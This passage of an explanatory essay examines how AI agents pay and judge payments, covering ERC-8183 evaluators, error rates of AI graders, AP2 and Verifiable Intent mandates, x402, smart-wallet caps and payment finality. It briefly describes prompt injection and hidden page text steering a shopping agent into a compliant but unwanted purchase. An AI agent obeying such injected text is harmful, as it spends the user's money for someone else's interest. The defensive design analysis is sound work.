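The evaluator can be a person, an AI system, another contract that checks a proof, or even the client. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, a developer who had run a similar marketplace since December 2025 said that its evaluator was an AI coordinator, and that for subjective tasks the evaluator was "where the real complexity lives". Another developer described sending high-stakes decisions to a person, who signs an approval or refusal before the job expires.

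Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can complete or reject jobs arbitrarily, and that the standard includes no dispute resolution. They suggest reputation systems or deposits for high-value jobs. The client gets a refund if the evaluator doesn't respond before the job expires, so a client who is also the evaluator could keep a good translation and recover the money by not responding. The standard's sample code can pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only for completed jobs, which gives a paid evaluator a financial incentive to approve bad work.

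Critics in the thread objected to the standard's title, "Agentic Commerce". One wrote that there was "nothing especially 'agentic' about it", since card companies already hold money in escrow. Another described it as a job registry with escrowed funds, and argued that the protocol should treat people and AI agents identically. They are right that the standard isn't specific to AI agents, because the contract never checks whether the client, provider or evaluator is a person or an AI agent. A bad evaluator would therefore be a problem even if all three were people.

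CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* accepts the criticism but still finds the standard useful. Most agent-payment protocols can prove that an agent had permission to spend, while this standard addresses whether the agent got what it paid for. The article also notes that when the client and provider belong to different organisations, whoever controls the evaluation has considerable power over the marketplace.

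### What 99 percent accuracy means

Suppose an AI judge decides whether each of 10,000 deliveries, worth 200 euros each, succeeded. Of these, 200 failed and 9,800 succeeded. The judge correctly classifies 99 percent of each group.

The judge correctly withholds payment for 198 of the 200 failures and wrongly releases it for 2. It also wrongly withholds payment for 98 of the 9,800 successes, or 1 percent. Of the 296 payments it withholds, 98, or 33 percent, are mistakes, though a seller who hears that the judge is 99 percent accurate might assume that almost every refusal is deserved.

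This happens because successful deliveries are so much more common than failures that even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If *f* is the share of deliveries that fail and *e* is the judge's error rate, the share of refusals that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *f*) / [*e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

With *f* at 2 percent and *e* at 1 percent, this gives 33 percent. If only 1 percent of deliveries failed, half of all refusals would be wrong. As sellers become more honest, a refusal becomes weaker evidence that a delivery failed.

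The judge still halves the total loss, but it shifts nearly all of the remaining loss from buyers to honest sellers. If the software paid every seller, buyers would lose 40,000 euros on the 200 failures. With the judge, mistakes add up to 20,000 euros, of which honest sellers lose 19,600.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

A second review of only the 296 refusals can correct many of these errors. Suppose the reviewer is also right 99 percent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the judge. The reviewer would release 97 of the 98 payments withheld in error, but also about 2 of the 198 that the judge was right to withhold.

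With a dispute window, the software instead pays the seller unless the buyer objects within, for example, three days, and the judge decides only the disputed cases. If 90 percent of the buyers with failed deliveries object in time, and no one else does, the judge decides 180 cases and gets about 2 wrong. The 20 buyers who missed the deadline also lose their money.

| Arrangement | Buyers who pay for a failed delivery | Sellers who go unpaid for a good one | Cases to judge or review |
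|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| AI judge, no review | 2 | 98 | 10,000 |
| AI judge, then a review of every refusal | 4 | 1 | 10,296 |
| Pay unless the buyer objects | 22 | 0 | 180 |

These numbers depend heavily on how many buyers object and how many sellers ask for review. If only half of the affected buyers object in time, 101 of them lose their money, about as many people as the unreviewed judge harms in total. If the second review covers only sellers who ask for it, and half of the wronged sellers don't ask, 49 of them stay unpaid. Some buyers will also object dishonestly, and a three-day window makes every honest seller wait three days.

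The dispute window also reduces wrongful refusals, even though the judge is no more accurate, because a disputed delivery is much more likely to have failed than an average one. A commenter on ERC-8183 similarly argued that settlement should be the default because challenges should be rare in a healthy economy. The low rate of disputes on Polymarket supports this, although its traders have money at stake and are probably more watchful than ordinary shoppers.

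BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK*, a toolkit for agents on another blockchain, adds a dispute window to ERC-8183. If the client doesn't object during the window after the provider submits the work, the work counts as approved. If the client objects, a group of approved voters can reject the work and return the money. But in BNB Chain's published life cycle, a disputed job that gets too few votes eventually expires, and the client gets a refund then too. From that description, it is hard to see how a provider facing an unfair objection would get paid. Designers of such systems have to decide what happens when too few voters vote, as well as when the client doesn't respond.

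### How AI judges compare with people

The 99 percent in the example was an assumption. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, measured how well an AI grader matched human experts on 50 pieces of work. Three experts marked each piece against detailed criteria, such as whether a figure fell within a stated tolerance. The AI grader agreed with them on 96.2 percent of criteria, while the experts agreed with one another on 99.8 percent. The grader passed 7.1 percent of the items that most experts failed, and failed 2.1 percent of those that most experts passed.

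At these error rates, the judge in the delivery example would wrongly release 14 payments and wrongly withhold 206, and 53 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. These figures are rough because the error rates apply to single criteria, not whole jobs. If a job had to meet ten criteria and a grader wrongly failed 2.1 percent of criteria, with independent errors, the grader would reject 19 percent of perfect work. Singh and colleagues avoid all-or-nothing scores in their benchmark partly because a single grading error could change the result.

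People agree much less when the standard is looser. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark, graders chose the better of two pieces of professional work. An AI grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people and an AI grader scored answers to business cases. The AI score was within ten percentage points of the human score 40 percent of the time, and two human graders' scores were that close 46.7 percent of the time.

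The three studies measured agreement differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a person is clearly more reliable than an AI judge when the criteria are precise, in which case the experts hardly ever disagreed, but only slightly more reliable when the criteria are vague. Replacing the AI judge with a person would therefore do little for a contract that requires "satisfactory" work without defining it.

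Wen and colleagues come closest to testing AI on decisions that released real money. They asked five models to resolve 259 disputed Polymarket markets and compared the answers with the final outcomes in UMA's system. The best model agreed with UMA 89.6 percent of the time and the worst 71.4 percent. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each decision, but the models could search the web and could still have found the outcome there. An answer that agrees with UMA may also be wrong. A model that answered "No" to the suit question would have matched a decision that many traders considered wrong.

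No published study seems to have compared AI and human judgments of whether a seller performed an ordinary commercial contract and then checked which were right.

### Does an AI judge need a route of appeal?

A simple argument says that it does:

1. A rule that needs interpretation gives its interpreter discretion.
2. Discretion over someone's money needs a route of appeal.
3. Therefore, an AI judge that interprets payment rules needs a route of appeal.

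Consistency doesn't remove discretion, so the fact that software can be very consistent is not a reason to doubt the first premise. Qwen Max, one of the models that Wen and colleagues tested, gave the same answer in all three attempts on 96 percent of the disputes. But a model that always counts a dark jacket and trousers as a suit has still settled a question that the rule left open, and whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions had some control over the answer.

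A better objection is that the parties could make the model's verdict itself the condition. They could agree to pay "if this model returns a pass", which leaves nothing to interpret, as with a coin toss. Two companies that have both tested the model might reasonably accept this. A shopper who ticked a box is less likely to have understood it, and someone who receives a food allowance may have had no choice.

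The second premise is too strong. People accept final decisions from referees, and companies that want a quick result often choose arbitrators whose decisions courts will rarely reconsider on the merits. For a ten-cent purchase, any review would cost more than the mistake. The premise is more plausible if it covers only cases where the sum justifies a review and the person who might lose it did not freely choose the judge. It then applies strongly to the food allowance, fairly well to a seller who has to accept a marketplace's terms, and hardly at all to an agent buying web data for a few cents.

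Defenders of AI judges can point out that human adjudicators also make mistakes, as the 71 percent agreement among experts suggests. This is a good reason not to require that a person hear every case first, but it does little to justify denying appeals. Legal systems allow appeals from human judges partly because those judges make mistakes.

A single AI model may also make the same mistake in every similar case, whereas people in a large group of adjudicators tend to make different ones. An appeal to the same model would therefore achieve little, and using several models helps only if their mistakes differ. ThoughtProof, a company developing evaluators for ERC-8183, reported in the discussion thread that it had tested three models from different providers. They agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases but disagreed on 10 of 50 difficult ones. Two of the three were almost equally strict, so the panel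 was less varied than it appeared. The company wrote the difficult cases itself, and the sample is too small to establish much. Still, sending only the disagreements to a person looks like an efficient way to find the cases that most need human review.

Some appeals would be needed even if the judge never misread a rule. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) includes an invented case in which an agent withholds a 340,000-euro payment to a Brazilian commodity trader. Three human reviewers conclude that the agent applied its rule correctly, but they release the payment anyway and recommend adding an exception to the rule. The panel is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how real ones would perform, but the case illustrates a reason for appeals that is missing from the original argument. Whoever wrote the rule may not have foreseen the situation, so even fixed automation with no discretion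 can produce a bad result.

Whatever rights the law provides, an appeal is useful only if the reviewer can see why the judge decided as it did and can still change the outcome. ERC-8183 makes the evaluator's reason optional and refunds the client as soon as the evaluator rejects the work. A translator could therefore convince a reviewer that the rejection was wrong and still go unpaid, because the contract no longer holds the 200 euros. To allow appeals, a designer would have to require a reason for every rejection and keep the money in escrow until the appeal period ended.

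## Giving an agent limited authority to pay

An AI agent that buys something for its user needs permission that a shop and a bank can check. The crudest form is a wallet, limited only by how much money the user puts in. That is tolerable when the agent buys data for a few cents at a time, but few people would give an agent free use of a bank account. For larger purchases, companies are developing mandates, which are signed, machine-checkable records of what an agent may buy or pay.

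### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as an open standard and announced it in September 2025. AP2 adds signed permissions and receipts to a purchase but doesn't move the money. The user usually pays by card, though the design also allows for bank transfers and stablecoins. AP2's core specification is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, and the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds data formats, worked examples and a threat analysis.

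The specification divides the work among five roles.

| Role | What it does | May a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, fills the basket and makes the purchase | Yes, and the specification expects one to |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms and obtains consent | No |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, such as card details, once it has checked the agent's authority | Yes, except for the checks |
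| Merchant | Provides the goods and the final price | Yes, except for the checks |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Yes, except for the checks |

The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and agrees to the terms, for example in a banking app or a phone's built-in wallet. A language model may never run this screen. The merchant and the payment companies may use language models to communicate, but they must use deterministic code to validate anything.

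These rules follow from AP2's assumption that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads, such as a product description, contains instructions that change its behaviour. AP2 therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. A model that ran the consent screen could display one set of terms and obtain a signature on another. If a model checked the spending limit, someone might get it to allow an exception.

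One company may take several or all of the five roles. AP2 gives the example of an agent's provider building the trusted surface into its own app. The user would then depend on that company to keep the consent screen separate from the agent.

### From an instruction to a payment

Suppose Marta asks her agent to buy her a waterproof jacket. She names one outdoor shop, sets a spending limit of 200 euros and gives the agent 24 hours.

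AP2 turns this into two mandates because the other parties need different information. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment network and the merchant's processor, and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. The card company doesn't need to know what is in the basket, and the merchant doesn't need to know Marta's spending limit. A merchant that knew the limit might be less likely to offer her a discount, and one that processes its own payments could still find it out.

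Each mandate has an open form and a closed form. The open mandate carries the user's constraints and doesn't yet refer to any particular purchase. The closed mandate authorises one specific basket and one specific payment. In Marta's case the process goes like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that names the shop, and an open payment mandate that names the shop as payee and sets the ceiling. Both expire after 24 hours. Both also contain the agent's public key, which lets others recognise its signature, so that no other agent can use them.
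2. The trusted surface displays the terms, confirms Marta's identity, perhaps by fingerprint, and signs both mandates once she agrees. Marta can then leave.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the goods, the price and the terms of sale.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this basket, and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different basket.
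5. The credential provider checks the closed payment mandate against the constraints in the open one. If it complies, the provider releases a payment token, which stands in for the card details and works only for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the shop the token and both checkout mandates. The shop's software confirms that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets the constraints, and then starts the payment.
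7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.

Two signed receipts complete the record. The processor sends a payment receipt to the agent, the credential provider and sometimes the payment network. The shop sends a checkout receipt to the agent. Each receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate it refers to. If a check fails, the receipt has an error code instead of a confirmation.

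Marta could also wait and approve the final basket. She would then sign the closed mandates herself, and the agent would only pass them on. AP2 calls this mode "human present" and the other "human not present". If Marta's request is too vague for the merchant to be sure what she wants, the merchant can switch to "human present" and bring her back to confirm. People might prefer to be absent so that an agent can buy limited tickets the moment they go on sale, an example Google gave when it introduced version 0.2.

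The specification leaves it to others to define how the agent works out what the user wants and how one agent could pass a mandate to another. It explains how to verify the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but not who decides the dispute, how long anyone must keep the records or how the parties would retrieve them.

### Verifiable Intent and the move to FIDO

Mastercard developed a closely related format with Google and released it in March 2026. The draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (version 0.1, 2026), defines a chain of three signed layers. The first, in which a credential provider such as a bank vouches for the user, lasts about a year. The second, in which the user signs limits for the agent, lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. The third, in which the agent signs the final purchase, lasts about five minutes. If the user is present, they sign the final purchase in the second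 layer, and the third isn't needed.

The design is close to AP2's open and closed mandates and is meant to work with AP2, but the two give somewhat different guidance on how long an authorization should last. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. Marta's 24 hours would be the shortest lifetime in Mastercard's range for an agent acting alone. A month is convenient for an agent that reorders groceries, but it also lets a compromised agent keep spending for a month.

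In Mastercard's format, software can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but it only records the product's name, brand, colour and size as "informational context". Mastercard's launch statement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), might suggest stronger enforcement, because its examples include buying a specific item in the right size. A shop's product code often identifies the size, so a mandate that lists permitted codes could enforce it. But if the record contains only the word "medium", an agent could still buy a large.

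Fourez also expects the record to help people resolve disputes quickly and fairly. It probably would, but the draft leaves dispute resolution out of scope, as AP2 does.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, announced on 28 April that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. Its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using both as the starting point for a common specification, so the details described here may change.

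### x402: request, payment, retry

The x402 protocol, which agents use for most of the tiny purchases counted earlier, has no equivalent of Marta's consent screen. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a challenge and response between the agent and the seller's server:

1. The agent requests something from the server, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies that it requires payment, and states the amount, the asset it accepts and the address to pay. The protocol takes its name from the web's standard code for this reply, 402.
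3. The agent repeats the request with a payment, or proof of one, attached.
4. The server verifies the payment and returns the forecast.

The agent often only signs an approval for the transfer. A company called a facilitator then submits the transaction to the blockchain and may cover the network fee.

The seller's quote and the agent's signature are enough to complete the purchase. If a server quotes 5 euros instead of 5 cents, only the agent's own software or wallet can block the payment. A spending limit there matters more under some newer pricing schemes, in which the agent approves a maximum and receives the final price later.

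Users can combine x402 with mandates. AP2 includes a sample in which an agent acting alone pays through x402 under signed mandates. For a forecast costing a few cents, though, keeping only a small balance in the wallet may be the only protection worth having.

### Limits that the ledger enforces

Mandates depend on merchants and payment companies to carry out the checks. On a blockchain, the owner of the money can write some limits into the code that controls it, and the network will refuse any transaction that breaks them. Zhang and colleagues group these controls into three types.

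A token allowance is the simplest way to give an agent limited authority to pay. The contract that manages a stablecoin records how much each approved address may take from the owner's balance. If Marta approves her agent for 200 euros in stablecoins and it spends 179, it has 21 left. A basic allowance doesn't restrict who receives the money and doesn't expire, so those 21 euros stay available until the agent spends them or Marta cancels the approval. Newer forms of approval can set more detailed terms.

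Role permissions limit what kind of action an agent can take. The agent sends its instructions through a smart contract, which lists the functions each role may use. A company could let its agent pay suppliers but not add a new supplier or withdraw the balance. The agent could still pay an existing supplier ten times too much unless the contract also limited amounts.

Smart wallets are more flexible. A smart wallet is a smart contract that runs its owner's checks before carrying out an instruction. It can restrict whom the agent pays, limit the number of payments per hour, and keep a running total of spending so that the agent can't exceed a cap.

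The exact wording of a cap affects how much an agent can spend. A wallet that allows 200 euros per calendar day would permit one 200-euro payment at 23:50 and another at 00:10. A 200-euro cap on any 24-hour period would block the second. A rule that requires Marta's approval for payments above 50 euros would let four 49-euro payments through without her approval, so she would also need a cumulative cap to limit the total.

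Zhang and colleagues list cumulative spending limits among the things a smart wallet can enforce, but later write that authorisation policies don't capture cumulative spending. Both can be true in different circumstances. A wallet can add up its own payments, but it can't count what the same user's agents spend from other wallets. If Marta gives five agents separate wallets with a limit of 200 euros each, they can spend 1,000 euros in total without any of them exceeding its limit.

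Unlike instructions to the agent, ledger limits hold even if the agent misunderstands its task or someone takes control of it. However, the wallet's code can read the amount, the time and the recipient's address, but not the goods being bought. Under AP2, the merchant's software can compare the goods with a list in the mandate. An agent that pays in stablecoins could be subject to both checks.

### Two purchases that pass every check

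Marta's agent looks through the shop's website. It might choose a waterproof hiking jacket for 179 euros, or a down jacket for 189 euros that is warm but soaks through in the rain.

| Check | Waterproof jacket, 179 euros | Down jacket, 189 euros |
|---|---|---|
| The open mandates carry a valid signature | Pass | Pass |
| The agent named in them signed the closed mandates | Pass | Pass |
| The shop is the one Marta named | Pass | Pass |
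| The price is no more than 200 euros | Pass | Pass |
| The purchase falls within 24 hours | Pass | Pass |
| The basket matches the shop's signed checkout | Pass | Pass |
| **Marta wanted it** | **Yes** | **No** |

No software checks the last row, because Marta mentioned rain only in her conversation with the agent. The shop can prove that she authorised a purchase of up to 200 euros, but she can truthfully say she didn't ask for this jacket.

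Zhang and colleagues call the underlying problem weak intent binding. In the systems they survey, the signatures tie a payment firmly to its amount and recipient but only loosely to what the payer wanted from it. They discuss a proposal to record proof of the user's intent on the ledger, where anyone could compare it with the payment, but no mainstream system has adopted it. Even if one did, the comparison would use the constraints the user had approved, so it would not flag the down jacket, which satisfies all of Marta's.

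They also describe misuse under valid authorisation, in which a manipulated agent can produce transactions that comply with every rule but serve somebody else's interests. The checks rely on an honest process having produced the transaction. The down jacket could be a case of this misuse. The agent may have taken the word "weatherproof" in an advertisement too literally, or hidden text on the page may have steered it towards the product with the highest margin, and the signed records would be identical in both cases.

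The mandate still limits Marta's loss from a single bad purchase to 200 euros, paid to a shop she chose. Without it, an agent with her card details could spend up to her card's limit at any shop that accepted them. AP2 makes roughly this claim in its threat analysis, that constraints limit the worst case even if the agent chooses badly. This is more accurate than its broader promise to address the risk of agents misreading their users.

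### Can tighter constraints solve the problem?

Marta could have excluded the down jacket by approving a list of three waterproof jackets. An open checkout mandate in AP2 can list acceptable items by product code, with the quantity of each. AP2's sample mandate, for example, allows one particular pair of gold trainers from one shop, with a ceiling of 200 dollars.

It would also have left the agent much less to do. Once Marta has found three suitable jackets, she has done most of the shopping, and the agent can only watch for a lower price or check which ones are in stock. That may suit someone buying trainers that sell out in minutes, but it is less useful to someone who wants help choosing.

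Some wishes are also hard to turn into a list. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. The price limit is easy to check, but "close to the main stage" has to become something definite, such as a list of seating blocks. Developers can add new types of constraint to the protocol if they specify a procedure for evaluating them that runs in deterministic code. Anything that needs judgement must therefore be settled before the user signs or left to the agent afterwards.

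The agent also drafts the mandate, so if it misunderstands Marta at the start, it may put the down jacket on the list. She can catch the mistake on the trusted surface, but people may not read such screens closely, and if she misses it, her signature will approve the jacket.

Even a perfect list can become outdated. If Marta cancels her trip an hour after signing, the mandate remains valid until it expires, and she has to remember to stop the agent. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, describes a related gap in Verifiable Intent, whose constraints cover what the agent may buy and how it may pay but don't make the purchase depend on circumstances at the time.

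### Who keeps count?

Marta's ceiling is also weak because it limits the price of each purchase, not the total. Both jackets cost less than 200 euros, but if the agent bought both under the same open mandates, it would spend 368 euros.

AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again after using it, unless the agent has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But this rule applies to the shopping agent, which the protocol otherwise treats as a potential attacker. AP2 suggests putting the agent's signing key behind deterministic code that checks each closed mandate before signing it, and requires developers to protect the receipts from tampering by the language model. Credential providers, payment networks and processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

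Repeat purchases need a different constraint. The user can set a total budget and how often the agent may buy, and the party that checks the mandate has to keep track of what the agent has already spent. This is straightforward if every payment goes through one credential provider, but harder when several companies each handle some of the payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend 300 dollars a month on groceries. The first three purchases fit the budget, but the fourth takes the total over it, even though the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

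In September, EMVCo, the technical body that maintains the specifications for chip cards, published a draft framework that addresses this problem (EMVCo, 2026). It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer in which the companies handling a payment could register, look up and update a user's instructions. EMVCo presents this as a complement to formats such as Verifiable Intent, mainly for recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a sale. The signatures would show what the user authorised, and the shared record would track how much of that authority was left.

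The draft was open for comment until the end of September, and no company has to adopt it. A shared record would also make it easier to enforce a cancellation everywhere at once. But it would hold a fairly complete account of what people had told their agents to buy, so the rules on who may search it would matter as much as the arithmetic.

### What a signed mandate proves

If Marta complains about the down jacket, the mandates and receipts will resolve many of the questions that usually complicate a dispute. They show that the agent's key signed for this jacket at this price, that the shop offered it on those terms, and that both the shop and the processor accepted the order. They also make it much harder for anyone to change the account of what happened afterwards. AP2 calls the combined record "non-repudiable", meaning that the parties can't plausibly deny their part in the purchase.

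The record is less conclusive about Marta's consent, because its strength as evidence of that depends on who signed the open mandates. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, a separate organisation such as her bank issues Marta a credential, and her approval produces a signature linked to it. In the other, the company that provides the agent confirms her approval and signs with its own key. The second is simpler to set up, but if Marta says she never approved the terms, the main evidence against her comes from the company whose agent made the purchase.

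A genuine signature also doesn't show that she understood the terms or that the agent interpreted her request sensibly. The best evidence of what she wanted is her conversation with the agent, which AP2 is designed to keep private from the other parties. This is reasonable, since most people wouldn't want every shop to receive a transcript, but it means the easiest records to produce in a dispute are the ones least likely to support her. Verifiable Intent could help, because its signed record can include a description such as "waterproof" even though no software enforces it.

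A successful checkout receipt confirms only that the shop accepted the order, and a successful payment receipt confirms only that the processor accepted the payment. Both receipts will look the same whether or not the jacket arrives.

A mandate may therefore protect the shop more than it protects the user. The shop used to have little proof that the cardholder had agreed to an agent's order, but now it has a signed spending limit and a purchase below that limit. Whether Marta has to bear the loss anyway depends on the law and the card network's rules.

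### Spending your own money and restricting someone else's

All these tools were built for people who want to limit an agent that spends their money. AP2 defines the user as the person who starts the task and provides the financial authority. Fourez applies the same assumption more broadly, writing that in uses of programmable money a consumer or business is "always delegating spending authority to a system". This describes Marta well, but not the holder of a 200-euro food allowance, who has delegated nothing and whose spending a ministry limits.

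A ministry could probably adapt the technology by signing an open mandate that lists approved grocers and permitted products, and letting the holder's agent use it to pay. The signatures would work as before, but they would prove the ministry's consent rather than the holder's, and the holder might never see the terms on a trusted surface. A smart wallet's code can likewise enforce a spending cap chosen by the owner or a list of shops chosen by a government, and the ledger would process both in the same way.

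Under AP2, software that meets a constraint it doesn't recognise must treat the constraint as failed. This is a sensible precaution for Marta, because the merchant can bring her back to approve the basket herself. It would suit the allowance holder less well, because he or she can't approve the basket and only the ministry has the authority to make an exception.

When a merchant or credential provider rejects a mandate, AP2 requires a signed receipt with an error code, and that receipt could be used to start a complaint. But the receipt goes to the shopping agent, a plain-language explanation is optional, and the protocol does not make anyone responsible for reconsidering the decision.

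Spending caps are even less helpful when an agent decides whether other people get paid. A cap limits how much an agent can pay out, so it doesn't prevent the agent from wrongly withholding money. In the earlier example of 10,000 deliveries, an agent could refuse to pay every seller and never come near its spending limit. To control such mistakes, a designer would need a limit on refusals, such as a maximum number or total value of payments that the agent may withhold before a person must review them. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent includes such a limit.

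## When a payment cannot be undone

Mandates and spending caps limit what an agent can pay, but some bad payments will still get through. Marta can probably return the down jacket to the shop and get her 189 euros back. If her agent had paid in stablecoins and the shop had then disappeared, she would have little hope of a refund. People would call that payment irreversible, a word that covers several problems that need different precautions.

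### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Technical finality is the point after which a ledger's own rules provide no way to remove an entry. On a bank's ledger, the bank's software sets that point. On some blockchains, finality is a matter of probability, because computers can briefly disagree about the latest entries. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, Satoshi Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power would have about one chance in 4,000 of replacing a payment once the network had added six more blocks, or batches of entries, after it. Six blocks take about an hour. Under the design Ethereum adopted in 2022, participants vote on blocks instead, and a payment normally becomes final in about 13 minutes.

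Legal finality is the point after which the law upholds a payment even if one of the parties goes bankrupt. Some insolvency laws used to date a bankruptcy from the previous midnight, so a bank that failed in the afternoon could put that morning's payments in doubt. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 stops insolvency courts from unwinding payments this way once the payments have entered a recognised settlement system. But the recipient of a final payment can't necessarily keep the money. An employer who accidentally pays a salary twice can't cancel the second transfer, but can usually demand the same amount back and sue for it.

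People also call a payment irreversible when nobody has to refund it. A refund is a new payment in the other direction, so any system that can make payments can make refunds. In practice, getting a refund depends on someone having both the duty and the money to make one.

Finally, a refund may come too late to repair the harm. A tenant whose rent payment fails may lose the flat, and a refund a month later won't get the flat back.

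### Five ways to pay

A payment can be irreversible in one of these ways but not in another. The table groups ether and bitcoin because both are native assets, which exist only as entries on their own blockchains and have no issuer. The last column covers how long someone may have to manage without the money, because that is the part of the harm a payment system affects; it cannot make up for a missed meal.

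| | When the entry becomes final | What the law adds | Route to a refund | Likely wait for the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The bank approves it in seconds, and the banks settle within days | Protection for the settlement between the banks | A chargeback, often available for about four months | Days to weeks |
| Instant bank transfer | Within about ten seconds in the euro area | Similar protection, from a moment that the system's rules define | A recall request, which the recipient can usually refuse | Days to weeks, if the recipient agrees |
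| Digital euro (planned) | When the settlement system records it or, offline, when both devices update | The proposed regulation would fix the same moment in law | Common dispute rules, still in preparation | Unknown |
| Stablecoin | Usually seconds to minutes, depending on the blockchain | Varies by country | None on the ledger, though the issuer may be able to freeze or replace tokens | Months, or never |
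| Ether or bitcoin | Minutes to about an hour | Varies by country | None on the ledger, apart from the recipient's goodwill or a change to the ledger itself | Weeks in one famous case, and nine years so far in another |

Card payments are the easiest for a buyer to reverse. If Marta's jacket never arrives, she can ask her bank for a chargeback, which requires the seller's bank to return the money under the card network's rules. The seller's bank makes a new payment, leaving the original settlement in place, and then tries to collect from the seller. It loses money if the seller has gone out of business. This protection is expensive. Sellers can't be sure of their income for months, and some buyers dispute purchases that had nothing wrong with them. Chargebacks would make no sense for the ten-cent data purchases that agents make.

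An instant transfer gives the seller certainty much sooner, but a payer who makes a mistake mostly has to rely on the recipient to return the money. If the payer never authorised the payment, the law may require the payer's own bank to refund it. The planned digital euro would be similarly quick. When used offline, it would work more like cash, and a person who lost the device would generally lose the money on it.

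Stablecoin payments are less final than they appear because stablecoins have issuers. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that users might well expect issuers to keep the power to freeze, destroy and move coins without the holder's private key. Nobody has comparable power over bitcoin. The briefing adds that people could technically change even Bitcoin's code, but the financial and social costs would be high.

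Correcting a payment before it becomes final is much easier than recovering the money afterwards. Under the digital euro's reservation of funds, for example, if an AI agent misjudged the delivery and kept the money on hold, a person could still pay the seller. If the agent wrongly paid the seller, the buyer would need a refund. An uncertain agent should not always withhold payment, however, because a hold that can be reversed on the ledger can still have effects outside it.

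### A block that someone lifts too late

Suppose the holder of the 200-euro food allowance reaches the till at half past six on a Friday evening. The shop has recently changed its registration number, but the ministry's list still has the old one, so the software refuses the payment. The holder leaves without the food. On Monday at nine, an official notices the complaint and corrects the list in a few seconds.

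The family has gone without the food for more than 62 hours, and the ministry can't give them back the weekend's dinners. Yet by the usual technical standards nothing irreversible has happened, because no payment became final, all 200 euros are still in the account, and the correction was almost instant. An instant override would have helped only if somebody had been available to use it on Friday.

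An expiry date can make a mistaken refusal more harmful. If the allowance lapses at midnight on the last day of the month and the refusal comes that evening, the holder loses the money as well as the meal. The ministry could partly avoid this by automatically extending the deadline when a refusal is under review.

A translator whose client's agent holds back 200 euros for two months may have a similar problem if the rent is due in the meantime. The harm from a hold depends on what the person needed the money for, which the ledger doesn't record. So an agent shouldn't assume that withholding is safe merely because someone can reverse it later. It usually is safe when the money is for an optional jacket, but when the money is for food or rent, it may be safer to pay and argue about it afterwards.

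### The DAO: a majority changed the ledger

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum that ran on smart contracts and let its members vote on where to invest. According to the project's DAO Wiki, an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's code on 17 June 2016. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, which was a third of the fund and worth $50–60 million at the time, according to Travers Smith.

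No bank or administrator could simply return the money. Fortune (2016) describes how a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to recover it and partly succeeded. They and everyone else had some time because The DAO's rules kept ether leaving the fund in a separate contract for several weeks before anyone could spend it.

The Ethereum community used that time to agree on a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that splits the ledger in two if some participants refuse to adopt it. The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. Buterin (2016), Ethereum's co-creator, reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, including what the attacker had taken and what the rescuers had secured. About 85 percent of miners, who ran the computers that added new blocks, followed the change. Members had collected about 4.5 million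 ether by the time Buterin made the announcement.

The fork moved funds from a list of accounts to the refund contract, according to the official specification, the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*. This special transfer, which the normal rules didn't allow, overrode the effect of the theft but left the record of it in place. It also didn't cancel the unrelated payments that people had made since. People often say the fork rewrote history, and Fortune called it a "full rollback", but neither description is accurate.

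Some participants rejected the fork and continued with the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the theft still stands. They objected that a majority that can take ether from a thief can take it from anybody, including someone who has made an unpopular but legitimate payment. A ledger like this can be changed, but it is difficult to persuade enough people to change it.

Changing the ledger was easier than usual in 2016 because the theft threatened the whole network. Ethereum's total market value was only about $1.5 billion, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), so the attacker had taken roughly 4 percent of it. Nobody would ask the operators of a global network to change the ledger over Marta's 189 euros or a month's food allowance.

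### The Parity wallets: locked money without a thief

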